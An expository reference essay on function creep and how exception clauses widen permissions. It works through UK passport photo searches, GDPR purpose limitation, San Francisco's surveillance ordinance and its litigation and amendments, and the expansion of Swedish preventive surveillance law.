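# Function creep in deployed AI systems and how exception clauses widen permissions

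## What function creep is and how to recognise it

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Scholars of surveillance and data protection use the term most. They apply it to databases, cameras and identity systems, nearly always as a criticism. Writers on AI have also adopted it.

The police use of British passport photographs is an example of function creep. Everyone who applies for a passport must supply a photograph. *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* says that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, processes these pictures to keep the passport system and the border secure, and for "other purposes ancillary to the issuance and cancellation of passports". Since at least 2019, police forces have also had face recognition searches run against the collection to identify unknown people.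 In *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, the journalists Wilding and Hymas reported 391 searches over five years, most of them in 2023, using figures they obtained under freedom of information law. A later count covering 31 forces, which the campaign group Privacy International published in *“Skyrocketing” scale of UK police's Secret Facial Recognition Searches*, rose from 2 searches in 2020 to 417 in 2023. The two counts come from different requests and do not agree, but both show heavy use by 2023. The Home Office did not publish its *Facial image search requests caseworker guidance* (2025) until September 2025.

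### Koops's definition

People used the term "function creep" for years without defining it precisely. An older Dutch account, *Function creep and privacy*, defines it as adding functions to systems meant for something else, or linking systems and data that had different functions. This definition covers many ordinary changes and doesn't make clear why anyone should object to them. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

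The proper activity of a system is what it ought to do, which is narrower than what it can do. A teaching page from Utrecht, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which someone could use to crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. Similarly, the passport database can match a still from a security camera, but its job is to support issuing and checking passports. Calling a use "proper" implies a norm, so somebody must have decided what the right use is.

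A transformative change is a change in kind rather than amount. Adding ten million photographs to the passport database would only make it bigger, but searching it for suspects turns it into a different kind of tool for the police, because everyone in it becomes a possible match during the search. The Home Office concedes part of this in its guidance, accepting that a search could affect the privacy of everyone in the database, including people who do not match.

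"Imperceptibly" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret. It is best read as meaning that the people affected, and often the institution too, do not notice that a series of small steps has added up to a change in kind. It cannot mean that nobody sees the change, because the officers who file the requests know what they are doing. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of "creep". Stealth implies an intent to hide the change, but the definition also covers change that is merely slow.

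Finally, the change is contestable, which is weaker than wrong. People who would have had a view about it missed the chance to give one. On Koops's account, to call something function creep is to make a move in an argument: the speaker claims that what looked like more of the same was a qualitative change, and calls for the debate that never took place. The defenders of the new use may then win that debate. (Koops also places the concept near slippery slope arguments, which are a separate matter.)

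Put more plainly, function creep is a gradual change in a system's regular use that passes an earlier limit without anyone openly deciding on the whole change. This definition suits permissions and contracts as well as databases.

### Innovation, open revision, misuse and scope creep

Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, called the phenomenon "an inherent feature of innovation", and most useful inventions do end up being used in ways their makers did not plan. Koops wrote in an earlier abstract of his article that function creep differs from innovation in that people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as a transformative one that needs discussion.

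Police custody photographs show how hard it can be to tell function creep from innovation. Forces in England and Wales had collected more than 43,000 photographs by 1872, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), and these formed the basis of early criminal records. Police have had a national face recognition tool since 2014 and now run over 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. The purpose is still to identify offenders, but the rules on taking photographs date from before computers could match faces quickly and accurately. According to Privacy International, many of the people in the database have no conviction. Because the purpose is the same, this counts as innovation by that test, but there is a fair case for calling it function creep given what the police now do with a photograph.

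In open revision, the people entitled to change a system's purpose announce the change and decide on it as a change of purpose. Even a bad decision made this way is not function creep. The passport searches have recently moved closer to open revision. In the December 2025 consultation, the Home Office asked the public in what circumstances police should be able to search passport and immigration photographs, and with what safeguards. In November 2026 it confirmed, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), that it intends to legislate and to set up an independent oversight body. Both steps were open, but they came some six years after the searches began, and the Home Office presented the searches as an existing practice that needed rules. A late decision can end function creep from then on, but it does not make the earlier searches open revision.

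Misuse by a single official also differs from function creep. A police officer who looks up a neighbour breaks a rule that colleagues still keep, and the remedy is discipline. If half the station does it and the sergeant knows, the regular use of the system has changed. Singapore's Covid contact-tracing data fits neither case neatly. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told Parliament that the police had asked for the data only once, for a murder case and under lawful powers. No official had broken a rule and there was no regular police use, yet the government still had to acknowledge its "error" in not having stated that such requests were possible.

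Project managers use the term scope creep when a project takes on more than its plan allowed. The University of Bristol's *Technology and “Mission Creep”* defines a related term, mission creep, as "the expansion of a project or mission beyond its original goals". Such expansion usually hurts the budget and the deadline. The same change can be both scope creep and function creep. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* mentions a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and is then used to track their attendance. This is scope creep for the contractor who has to build the attendance reports, and function creep for the workers if their employer had told them the system was only for the gates.

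One more neighbour needs only a mention: safeguard rollback, in which the checks on a power weaken while its stated purpose stays the same.

### Purpose limitation and the word "incompatible"

Data protection law has a rule aimed at function creep, called purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not processed further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Britain keeps its own version of the GDPR.

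Under the GDPR, an organisation may use data for a new purpose if that purpose is not "incompatible" with the original one. The regulation treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible in advance, subject to safeguards. For other purposes, Article 6(4) lists factors to weigh, but gives no weights or threshold: the link between the two purposes, the context of the collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. Conaty, in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, told Irish solicitors that there was little guidance from after the GDPR on how to make the assessment, and that older guidance and case law might still apply.

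Two lawyers could apply these factors to the passport photographs and disagree without either misreading the law. One could argue that a passport exists to establish who somebody is, and that a detective with an image from a camera wants to know the same thing. The other could reply that people have to hand over the photograph to travel, that face data is sensitive, and that a false match may put an innocent person under suspicion.

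Other considerations can also override the original purpose. The ICO's checklist calls for a compatibility check or specific consent only where the new purpose is not a legal obligation or a function set out in law, so a legislature can remove the need for either by statute. Kornweitz adds that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the purpose limitation principle in the name of national security. In its consultation, the Home Office listed the fact that data "was acquired for another purpose" as one of several factors in judging how far a search intrudes on privacy, which means other factors can outweigh it.

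Companies rarely collect customer data explicitly to train a machine learning model, according to Funta and Kohlenz in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*. More often, they later turn to data they already hold and use it for prediction, personalised advertising or customer profiling. An organisation that foresees this has an incentive to state its original purpose so broadly that it covers almost any later use, which avoids a dispute over whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose.

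### The objection that these systems have no fixed purpose

Kornweitz disputes an assumption behind the discussion so far, that an algorithmic system has a purpose to depart from. He writes that face recognition and similar technologies are "built to be repurposed", and that the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. A model that recognises tents in satellite images can help an aid agency estimate the population of a camp, but an army could use the same model to find the camp.

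Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, asked whether European policymakers were building function creep into their policy on internet-connected devices from the start. *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who observed that the techniques for spotting credit risks and fraud also work for tracking terrorists, and judged creep "all but irresistible" for that reason.

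Kornweitz goes further than either. He argues that function creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems, and that calling it an exception implies that someone had the system under control and that the new use was a malfunction. Calling it an exception also hides the question of who got to define the system's purpose. His main case is the World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency that registers aid recipients' biometric data with the help of local partners. When the WFP announced a partnership with the American data firm Palantir to streamline logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. According to the WFP, Palantir had no access to the recipients' data. The danger to the workers came from a use that people could now imagine, but the system's activities had not changed, so Koops's definition does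 not cover it.

The best reply to Kornweitz accepts his point about the technology. An empty room suits almost any use, but if a landlord promises tenants that it will stay a nursery and then turns it into a gym a few evenings at a time, they have a legitimate complaint. The room's adaptability doesn't excuse the broken promise. Function creep in the plainer wording requires a stated limit, and people can breach that limit whether or not the thing has a natural purpose. If anything, Kornweitz's account is a reason to care more about stated limits, because it implies that the engineering will not keep anyone within them.

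This reply does not cover the Syrian case, which is better described as a different harm than as function creep. It also does not settle who should have a say in setting the limit. Both gaps limit what the concept covers, but neither affects the passport case.

The objection is stronger against general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The passport database at least had an original purpose, whereas a developer trains a general-purpose model without a single purpose in mind and sells access to customers who find their own uses for it. Drafting a contract, ranking job applicants and summarising intercepted messages are technically much the same activity, so it is hard to say what the model's "proper activity" is. Most limits on such a model are ones that someone has written into the company's rules for customers, the settings that determine which files an agent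 may access, or the conditions of a government approval. If nobody has written a limit, a new use may be alarming, but it is not function creep. If the company that wrote a limit can reword it at will, that limit may give users little to rely on.

### A working test

The following test is this reference's own, not Koops's. It has three questions:

1. Did someone state a limit on the system's use?
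2. Has regular use passed that limit?
3. Did those entitled to set the limit openly decide on the change as a whole?

A case passes the test, and counts as function creep, if the answers are yes, yes and no.

A hypothetical town library installs cameras to count visitors, and a notice at the door promises that they are for counting only. One winter the staff use the footage to find a lost child. Later they use it to investigate a stolen bicycle, and after two years a clerk checks it every Monday for people the library has barred. The council approved the notice but has never discussed these other uses. This is function creep, even though there was a decent reason for each new use.

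In a second invented town, the council publishes a plan to use the same kind of cameras to check for barred visitors. The council quotes the old notice, says it is withdrawing the promise, hears objections and approves the plan by one vote. This case fails the test for function creep. The visitors may well be worse off than in the first town, since the checks start at once and cover everybody, but they had a chance to contest the decision.

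The passport searches are a less clear case than the other two. They were plainly regular by 2023, and there was no open decision on them in those years, but the answer to the first question is in doubt. David Davis, a Conservative MP, told Wilding and Hymas that people had not provided the data for these purposes. The Home Office says it may share the photographs to prevent or investigate crime under the Royal Prerogative, the powers that ministers hold without an Act of Parliament. On balance this looks like function creep, although the original limit was never very firm.

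It is not much firmer now. In one passage of its August guidance, the Home Office (2026) wrote that it had limited searches requested by its own officers to serious crime, national security and the protection of life. In another, it allowed them to request searches connected with border security, immigration or nationality, and searches to find out whether a person "has acted unlawfully". Its November announcement of the planned law, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), does not mention passport photographs.

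The third question includes the words "as a whole" because of cases such as Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers. Eurodac was created to help determine which member state had to handle an asylum application. When EU legal advisers cleared the plan in the 1990s, they ruled out using the database for "starting criminal investigations against asylum seekers" (Kuşkonmaz, 2013). At first, each record held little more than fingerprints, gender, a date and a member state, according to EDRi's *Eurodac database repurposed to surveil migrants*. A 2013 regulation let police forces and Europol consult the fingerprints in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a further revision, which the EU Migration Law Blog covers in *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database*. The lawyer Eleonora Celoria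 (2025) had concluded by 2017 that Eurodac had gone beyond its original purpose.

The police access and the later proposal both went through public lawmaking, so a defender can call them open revision in instalments. But lawmakers who vote on an amendment compare it with the current rules, not with the original assurance, and by 2016 the current rules already included police access. A practical sign of open revision is that the deciding body states the original limit and acknowledges giving it up, as the second town did. The answer to the third question is then yes. If the body approves only the latest addition, the changes together still count as function creep, though a milder case than a secret one, because people could object to each step but not to the total. Taken alone, the 2013 decision on police access was open revision. Whether Eurodac as a whole is function creep depends on whether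 lawmakers were ever shown the full change from the 1990s advice when they voted.

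## How an exception clause works: San Francisco's surveillance ordinance

People can use a system beyond its original limits without breaking a rule, because the rule itself may allow exceptions. An exception clause lifts a rule in stated circumstances, for stated people or for a stated time. Most rules need one. A city may bar its police from using a new camera system until the council has voted on it, but still want them to use it when a gunman is at large. But people can stretch an exception, like any other permission, to cover more than it was meant to.

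### Six parts and five kinds

An exception has six parts: its trigger, who may invoke it, what it allows, how long it lasts, what record it leaves and who reviews it. A library might promise to use its cameras only to count visitors, but let the head librarian watch one hour of footage to look for a missing child. The librarian must record the viewing in a log that the council reads each month. All six parts of this exception are narrow. If the library replaces "a missing child" with "a safety concern", the trigger becomes loose, and the one-hour limit protects visitors much less because safety concerns come up every week. If the council then stops reading the log, nobody outside the library will know how often the librarian uses the exception.

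An exception widens what is allowed if it qualifies a prohibition, and narrows it if it qualifies a general permission. For example, staff gain a power under the rule "staff may not watch the footage, except to find a missing child" and lose one under "staff may watch the footage, except from the children's room." Lawyers therefore disagree about how generously to read an exception, and which side wants the generous reading depends on the kind of exception.

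Exceptions to prohibitions come in several kinds. An emergency exception lifts the rule while a danger lasts. An existing-use exception, or grandfathering, lets people continue what they did before the rule began. A discretionary exception, or waiver, lets an official set the rule aside case by case. Some rules exempt a whole body, such as a prosecutor's office. Others permit an open-ended purpose. The Home Office, for example, holds its photographs for "other purposes ancillary" to issuing passports. San Francisco's surveillance ordinance included the first four kinds when it passed in 2019, and an open-ended purpose was added in 2022.

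### What chapter 19B requires

In June 2019 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 10–1 to regulate surveillance by city departments. The Board's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) added Chapter 19B to the city's Administrative Code. Its central rule requires a department to get the Board's "approval by ordinance" of a written policy for surveillance technology before it acquires or borrows the technology, uses it for a new purpose, or agrees with an outside body to share it. The chapter covers cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors, among other technologies. It also bans city departments from using face recognition.

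Under the 2019 text, the department seeking approval first wrote an impact report on the technology's costs and its likely effect on civil liberties. A city body, the Committee on Information Technology, used the report to draft a policy, held a public hearing and made a recommendation. The Board then voted, and could approve only if the benefits outweighed the costs and the policy safeguarded civil rights.

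Three exceptions to this rule matter most, and their six parts differ a good deal.

| Part | Emergency | Existing technology | District Attorney and Sheriff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Possession or use before the chapter took effect | The office certifies that it needs the technology to investigate or prosecute |
| Who may invoke it | Any department | Any department | Those two offices |
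| What it allows | Use solely to respond to the emergency | Continued use and data sharing | Acquisition and use outside the chapter |
| How long it lasts | Seven days, or until the emergency ends if sooner | Until the Board enacts a policy | No limit |
| Record | Report to the Board within 60 days | Inventory within 60 days, proposed policy within 180 | Public letter naming the technology |
| Review | The Board receives the report | The Board, once a policy reaches it | The Board may hold a hearing |

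The emergency exception is the narrowest. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines exigent circumstances as "an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious physical injury" that requires immediate use of the technology. It also requires the department to dispose of data unrelated to the emergency, unless the data is relevant to an ongoing investigation or the law requires the department to keep it. The exception's weakness is that the Board may not learn of a week's surveillance until almost two months after it began.

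The clause on existing technology has no such end date. A department "possessing or using" a technology before the chapter took effect "may continue its use" of it "until such time as the Board enacts an ordinance" on the department's policy. An earlier draft of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* required the department to stop using the technology if the Board had not approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it. The Board reversed this in May 2019. At the same meeting, it extended the deadline for departments to submit their policies from 120 to 180 days, partly at the police chief's request, according to Hussain, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition*.

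There was a decent reason for the reversal, since under the draft a slow Board could have forced the city to switch off the cameras on its buses. But the passed version removed the pressure on departments to get a policy approved, because they could now carry on if the Board did nothing. The committee could also extend the 180 days for "good cause", by up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions.

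### The Union Square cameras

A year later, the police relied on a camera network that the city did not own. It belonged to the Union Square Business Improvement District, a nonprofit corporation that property owners formed in a downtown shopping area. Hussain, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), the lawyers for three activists who later sued the city, write in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that the network had more than 300 high-definition cameras with remote zoom.

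After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, thousands of people protested in San Francisco. On 30 May people rioted around Union Square and looted shops. The next day an officer emailed the business district asking for live access to its cameras "to monitor the potential violence today for situational awareness and enhanced response". The district provided a remote link for 48 hours and then extended it to 7 June. The police did not ask the Board. The arrangement became public in July, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released records it had obtained, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco* (2020).

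The police seem to have watched very little. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, by the city's lawyers, Herrera and Snodgrass (2021), states that one officer looked at the feed on a laptop several times, for less than a minute each time, to check that no crowds were forming. She saw no activity and took no screenshots or notes. Yet she wrote to the district afterwards that the access had been "extremely helpful" during "the multiple demos that came through the area".

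The emergency exception fitted these facts badly. Hussain and colleagues argued that the looting was over by the early hours of 31 May, and that neither the first request nor the request for an extension gave specific facts about an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The city defended the access under the clause on existing technology instead of the emergency exception, citing police use of the cameras at an earlier parade.

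### Williams v. San Francisco

The activists, Hope Williams, Nathan Sheard and Nestor Reyes, sued in October 2020. They asked the court to declare that the city had broken chapter 19B and to forbid further use of private camera networks without the Board's approval.

The city argued that the police had used the technology before Chapter 19B took effect in July 2019. That June, they had asked the same business district for access to its cameras during the Pride celebration and had received it for up to 24 hours. The Board had not yet enacted a policy on the technology, and the city argued that the clause allowed the police to continue using it until the Board did. Herrera and Snodgrass added that the Board had deliberately chosen not to disrupt the way departments already worked. They also argued that the clause would have no effect if the approval rule covered existing technology too.

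The Board gave the ordinance final approval on 4 June 2019. An officer asked for the Pride access on 19 June, and the ordinance took effect on 15 July. Under the city's reading, using the cameras for one day between passage and the effective date was enough to exempt later use with no fixed end. Whether or not the police planned this, any department could have done the same with any technology it tried in those weeks.

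The activists' lawyers replied that "possessing or using" describes something ongoing. When the supervisors discussed the clause, they and a city witness had talked about bus cameras, body-worn cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors, all of which departments had used for years and controlled themselves. The police did not control the Union Square cameras, and needed fresh permission and new login details each time. Before the Super Bowl in February 2020, the district refused a request for remote access and invited officers to watch from its control room instead.

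Hussain and colleagues also argued that the clause lets a department "continue" its use, whereas in 2020 the police went from a day's access to some of the cameras to eight days' access to the whole network. They said the city had produced no evidence that the police had met the deadlines for listing the technology and proposing a policy. On appeal, they added that California's constitution requires courts to read exceptions to transparency laws narrowly (Hussain, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022, *Brief of Plaintiffs and Appellants*).

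The point about "continue" seems the best of these. The grammar of "using" doesn't settle much, because a single use is arguably still a use. It is harder to see how a department continues a one-day arrangement by making a much larger one eleven months later.

On 9 February 2022, trial court judge Richard Ulmer ruled for the city, finding that the Pride access brought the cameras within the clause. He rejected the argument that the earlier use had been too slight to count. The activists appealed, but before the appeal was decided, the Board approved a police policy on private cameras. In June 2023 the California Court of Appeal dismissed the case, *Williams v. City of San Francisco*, as moot. The judges wrote that the police were still doing the same thing, but that the rules had been "changed by the body with authority to set those rules".

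The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the police had acted lawfully in 2020, so it did not rule on the trial court's reading of the clause. It also declined to interpret the clause for future cases, because it was not "self-evident" that disputes about technology from before 2019 would remain frequent.

### The 2022 policy on live monitoring

Mayor London Breed and the police department wanted wider access than the emergency exception gave them. Breed argued that the 2019 ordinance left neighbourhoods and retailers vulnerable, according to Criminal Legal News. She had earlier described the police as "hobbled" in life-threatening incidents, citing active shooters, hostage taking, kidnapping and looting. Most of these would already meet the exception's test of imminent danger to life, but looting often would not, so it best supports her case for a new rule.

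In *The City Approves SFPD's Surveillance Technology Policy Ordinance 22-135* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department argued more generally that video is objective evidence, that it can clear innocent people as well as identify offenders, and that many camera owners want to help. GCN (2022) reported that Breed called the proposal a "sensible policy" that would give officers another tool while holding offenders accountable.

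The Board approved the policy on 27 September 2022, by 7 votes to 4, according to NCJA's *San Francisco OKs Police Surveillance via Private Cameras*. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2023), officers may watch a private camera live in three situations:

- an emergency, as chapter 19B defines it;
- "Significant Events with public safety concerns", but only to decide where to place officers because of crowd sizes or other imminent hazards;
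- a specific criminal investigation, if an officer of at least captain's rank confirms in writing that the police have credible information of criminal activity.

Under the policy, the owner may refuse a request unless the police have a warrant or other court order. The connection must end within 24 hours, and officers may not record the live feed or use face recognition on it. The department must send the Police Commission quarterly reports that list each request, the captain's reasons for granting it, and whether the images led to charges.

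Critics focused on the triggers. Mission Local (2022) reported objections that "significant event" was vague and that a misdemeanour would be enough. Reason reported that Jennifer Jones of the ACLU pointed out that California's misdemeanours include posting an advertisement on public property without permission. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that offences such as vandalism happen on nearly every street in the city on any given day. Requiring a captain's approval should stop an officer from watching a street on a whim, but a captain who wants to approve a request will rarely lack a misdemeanour to cite. The 24-hour rule also does not expressly prevent a new request the next day.

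The rules on protests show how exceptions can pile up. The policy generally permits live monitoring in the listed situations. An exception for activities that the First Amendment protects, such as demonstrations, narrows this permission. A further exception widens it again by letting police watch a demonstration in an emergency, or to place officers "due to crowd sizes or other issues creating imminent public safety hazards". In 2020 the officer with the laptop was checking whether crowds were forming in Union Square. The policy would probably allow much the same today, though for a day at a time.

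### An expired sunset clause and Proposition E

The supervisors had approved the policy as a trial, with a sunset clause that would end it after fifteen months unless it was renewed. In its announcement, the city said that the Board would use a year's worth of police data to reevaluate the policy.

The policy expired on 6 February 2024 without a renewal. In September, the Board voted 11–0 to remove the sunset clause. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Policy for Police Department Use of Non-City Entity Surveillance Cameras* (2024), any police use of private cameras since February that had followed the expired policy "shall be deemed authorized". A sunset clause is supposed to end a power if lawmakers don't act, but here the lapse had no consequences for the police because the Board later approved any use that had followed the old rules.

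By then San Francisco's voters had changed the ordinance more deeply by approving Proposition E in March 2024. It lets the police acquire or use a new surveillance technology first and submit a policy for it within a year. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, they may keep using the technology after that year "unless the Board adopts an ordinance that disapproves the Policy". The measure also exempted body-worn cameras, fixed public safety cameras and drones in vehicle pursuits from the Board's approval process. The chief of police, acting alone, can now authorise new public cameras.

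Supporters of Proposition E argued that paperwork kept the police from using helpful technology. The approval process was slow, and a trial period can produce evidence that a hearing cannot. If a tool proves useless in its first year, the Board never has to consider it. But a department that has already bought equipment, trained officers and built cases with it is in a much stronger position when the Board considers the policy, and the Board has to act to stop the police from using it.

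The rule for what happens when the Board does not act changed twice. The early draft of 2019 would have made departments stop using existing technology if the Board did nothing. The ordinance as passed let them keep using existing technology but still required a vote before they used anything new. Since Proposition E, the police can also keep using new technology if the Board does nothing.

In December 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2024) loosened some of the remaining procedure. The departments that use the technology now draft the policies, which the technology committee used to do, and report on their surveillance every two years instead of every year. The committee still holds a public hearing on each new policy and makes a recommendation.

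### What the auditors found in 2025

*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, October 2025) examined how this worked in practice. The city's auditors found six police reports on emergency use. Four reached the Board on time, one was 8 days late and one was 45 days late. The department said that the first late report was its first of the kind, and that in the other case staff had been unsure whether the ordinance applied. The auditors thought both explanations were reasonable.

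Two of the six reports were late, which was more serious because the city had given no single body the job of monitoring emergency use, complaints or the posting of documents. The auditors could review only the reports that departments had posted online, and the ordinance did not require departments to post them. If a department used a technology in an emergency and never reported it, the city might never find out.

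The backlog of existing technology was a larger problem. More than five years after the ordinance passed, 31 technologies from before 2019, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots, still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The committee, which had one full-time employee for the ordinance, blamed the pandemic, limited staff and the need for legal review. The city had approved 53 policies by August 2024, so the process was working, though slowly. In July 2024 the group Secure Justice took legal action against the city over police policies that were years overdue, although the Court of Appeal had doubted that old technology would keep causing disputes.

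Some of the routine reports contained almost no information. In its annual report on its drones, the Fire Department wrote only, "The technology has been used according to policy." The San Francisco police reported the number of gunshot detection alerts, whereas San Jose's report for 2023 showed that 64 per cent of its alerts were correct and 19 per cent were false. San Jose's figures can help a supervisor judge whether the technology is worth its cost.

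The auditors mainly proposed matching the amount of review to the risk. San Francisco used the same process to review a device that anonymously counts park visitors and a drone capable of face recognition. It also exempted some of the riskiest uses because of who owned the equipment. The District Attorney had 26 exempt technologies and the Sheriff had 22. San Jose instead considers what a technology is for, how sensitive and identifying the data are, and whether people have consented. Its privacy office can usually approve a low-risk use with minimal review, but a high-risk use requires public consultation and a city council vote.

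This is a good argument about where to spend scarce staff time, and it would answer much of the complaint about paperwork behind Proposition E. It would also shift the dispute to how risk is classified, because a department in a hurry would have a reason to call its project low-risk. San Jose deals with this through a separate privacy office, with four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI.

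The Board of Supervisors rejected the proposal. It replied that the committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and also that the city treated all surveillance technologies as having risk, for consistency. These statements are hard to reconcile. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested. The City Administrator's office accepted the other five recommendations. It had already named the committee as the body to issue standards and guidance, and it promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough resources.

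### Which parts were loose, and the working test

The emergency exception had a narrow trigger and a strict seven-day limit, but nobody had to check the reports. Review was even weaker under the exemption for the District Attorney and the Sheriff, since each office certifies its own need and may declare that even explaining that need would obstruct its work. The clause on existing technology was loose in both its trigger and its duration, and the trial court accepted a single day's use as enough to trigger it. The 2022 policy kept the duration short and the record detailed, but its trigger was loose because it covered "significant events" and minor crimes. Its fixed end date stopped applying in 2024. Proposition E requires no triggering event, and it sets no end date unless the Board votes against a policy.

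The working test gives different results for different stages. Chapter 19B set a clear limit by requiring approval before use. Police sought live access to the Union Square cameras five times, counting the Pride request from before the law took effect, and the Board did not decide on the practice until 2022. But five requests and a few minutes of viewing hardly amount to regular use, and the trial court held that the 2020 access stayed within the exception, so this was at most a borderline case of function creep. The 2022 vote was open revision, because the Board considered live monitoring itself, heard the objections and approved it. Proposition E was also open revision, because even people who think it a bad law can see who made the decision and when.

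The clause on existing technology fits the test better than the cameras do. The Board created it to carry departments through a transition, and gave them 180 days, with possible extensions, to propose their policies. The committee formally granted only one extension, of 90 days, but dozens of technologies stayed in use for years without a policy. Nobody openly decided to turn the transition into a standing permission, although the ways departments used the technologies may not have changed. The San Francisco Administrative Code (2019), as the Board amended it in December 2024, no longer includes the 180-day deadline. Instead, the committee must publish a count every six months of the technologies still waiting for a policy.

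## How exceptions become precedents and safeguards are later removed

San Francisco changed the exceptions in a single ordinance over about five years. A power can also grow from one law to the next over several decades. In some cases, lawmakers make a narrow exception, and a later government cites it as proof that a wider power is nothing new. In others, lawmakers accept a power because of the checks that come with it, then later remove those checks because they hinder its use.

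In the earlier library example, someone might propose watching the footage for bicycle thieves too, arguing that the librarian already watches it for missing children. The librarian might then complain that the log takes too long to fill in, and the council might stop requiring it.

In Swedish law on preventive surveillance, which is surveillance before there is reasonable suspicion of a particular crime, exceptions became precedents and safeguards were later removed. Markus Naarttijärvi, a legal scholar who studied decades of Swedish legislative papers for his doctoral thesis, describes these changes up to 2022 in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

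### The Terrorist Act as a precedent

Sweden passed its Terrorist Act in 1973. According to *Explaining the 1973 policy innovation*, it was a direct and very fast response to the Bulltofta hijacking of the year before. The act covered foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as suspected members of a terrorist organisation but had to let stay, because international law forbids sending people back to persecution. With a court order, the authorities could tap these people's phones while they stayed, to make sure that neither the people nor their organisations engaged in terrorism.

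This usually affected zero to three people a year. Lawmakers acknowledged that the act departed from normal legal safeguards and accepted it only because it applied to a tiny group who were due to leave the country anyway.

Two official inquiries later refused to extend the act. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered applying it to Swedish citizens and to foreigners who were not facing deportation. In 1988 the committee concluded that the evidence required under the act was already so slight that nobody could justify using it on weaker suspicions. It saw the exception as stemming from Sweden's right to decide which foreigners may stay, and added, "To make further exceptions is out of the question." A second inquiry largely agreed in 1989, although its members believed terrorist acts were as frequent as ever or becoming more so.

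The limit held until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London. In 2007 parliament passed the Prevention Act, which let the Swedish Security Service use preventive electronic surveillance against terrorism and certain other crimes against national security. The target no longer had to be a foreigner awaiting deportation. The government cited the existing rules for those foreigners to argue that the new powers were neither unprecedented nor a significant departure. Naarttijärvi calls this "very skillful cherry-picking".

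The government was right that Sweden already had preventive wiretaps. But the lawmakers of 1973 and the committee of 1988 had defended them with a reason that applied only to foreigners facing deportation, so it could not justify wiretapping everybody else. The government could have argued instead that the bombings had changed what Sweden needed and that the old limit should go. That would have been a respectable argument, and parliament would have had to discuss the limit.

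In 2012, a further law, known as the Gathering Act, gave law enforcement agencies access to stored communications metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content, such as who called whom and where the phone was. The agencies no longer needed a particular level of suspicion, as long as the data could be of "particular importance" in preventing or detecting crimes that could bring two years or more in prison. In its bill, the government warned that "excessive regulation" might hinder collection.

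The agencies could also approve their own requests. The government said this would be faster, and that intelligence work was less suitable for a court because it involved a "citizen perspective" more than a dispute between two sides. It is hard to see why an agency that wants the data would take the citizen's perspective better than a judge.

Sweden changed this part of the law in 2019, after the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its Tele2 judgment that a court or an independent authority must approve access to such data. Prosecutors now make the decision. They are organisationally separate from the police, but Naarttijärvi doubts whether they are independent enough to satisfy the judgment.

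Naarttijärvi describes these reforms as function creep, and the working test mostly supports him. Lawmakers stated a limit in 1973 and the committee restated it firmly in 1988. The laws of 2007 and 2012 then made preventive surveillance a standing part of police and intelligence work. Parliament voted on both laws in public, so this was not a secret change. But in 2007 the government presented the old exception as a precedent and did not admit that it was giving up the old limit, so the vote was not an open decision on the whole change. Like Eurodac, Sweden is a milder case of function creep than a hidden one. (Whether the first exception caused the later ones, or only made them easier to defend, is a separate question.)

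### Two safeguard rollbacks

Naarttijärvi finds that safeguard rollbacks, which weaken the checks on a power without changing its purpose, usually follow the same course. Parliament creates a power with strict limits to make it proportionate, and someone later argues that the limits make the power ineffective.

His first example is the level of suspicion required by the Prevention Act. In 2007 the Security Service needed "particular reasons to assume" that a specific individual would commit one of the listed crimes, and belonging to an organisation was not to be decisive. The government cited the Terrorist Act as a precedent for the new law, but stressed this individual assessment as a safeguard that set the two apart.

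A later evaluation found that the Security Service could rarely meet this standard. Evidence of a crime not yet committed is hard to find, and strong evidence would normally lead the police to open an ordinary investigation into preparation of a crime. In 2015 parliament therefore changed the standard to a "significant risk" that the person would engage in the listed crimes. It also brought back the link to an organisation, so if there is a significant risk that a group will engage in such crimes, the Security Service needs only a weaker suspicion that a member, or someone acting for the group, will support them.

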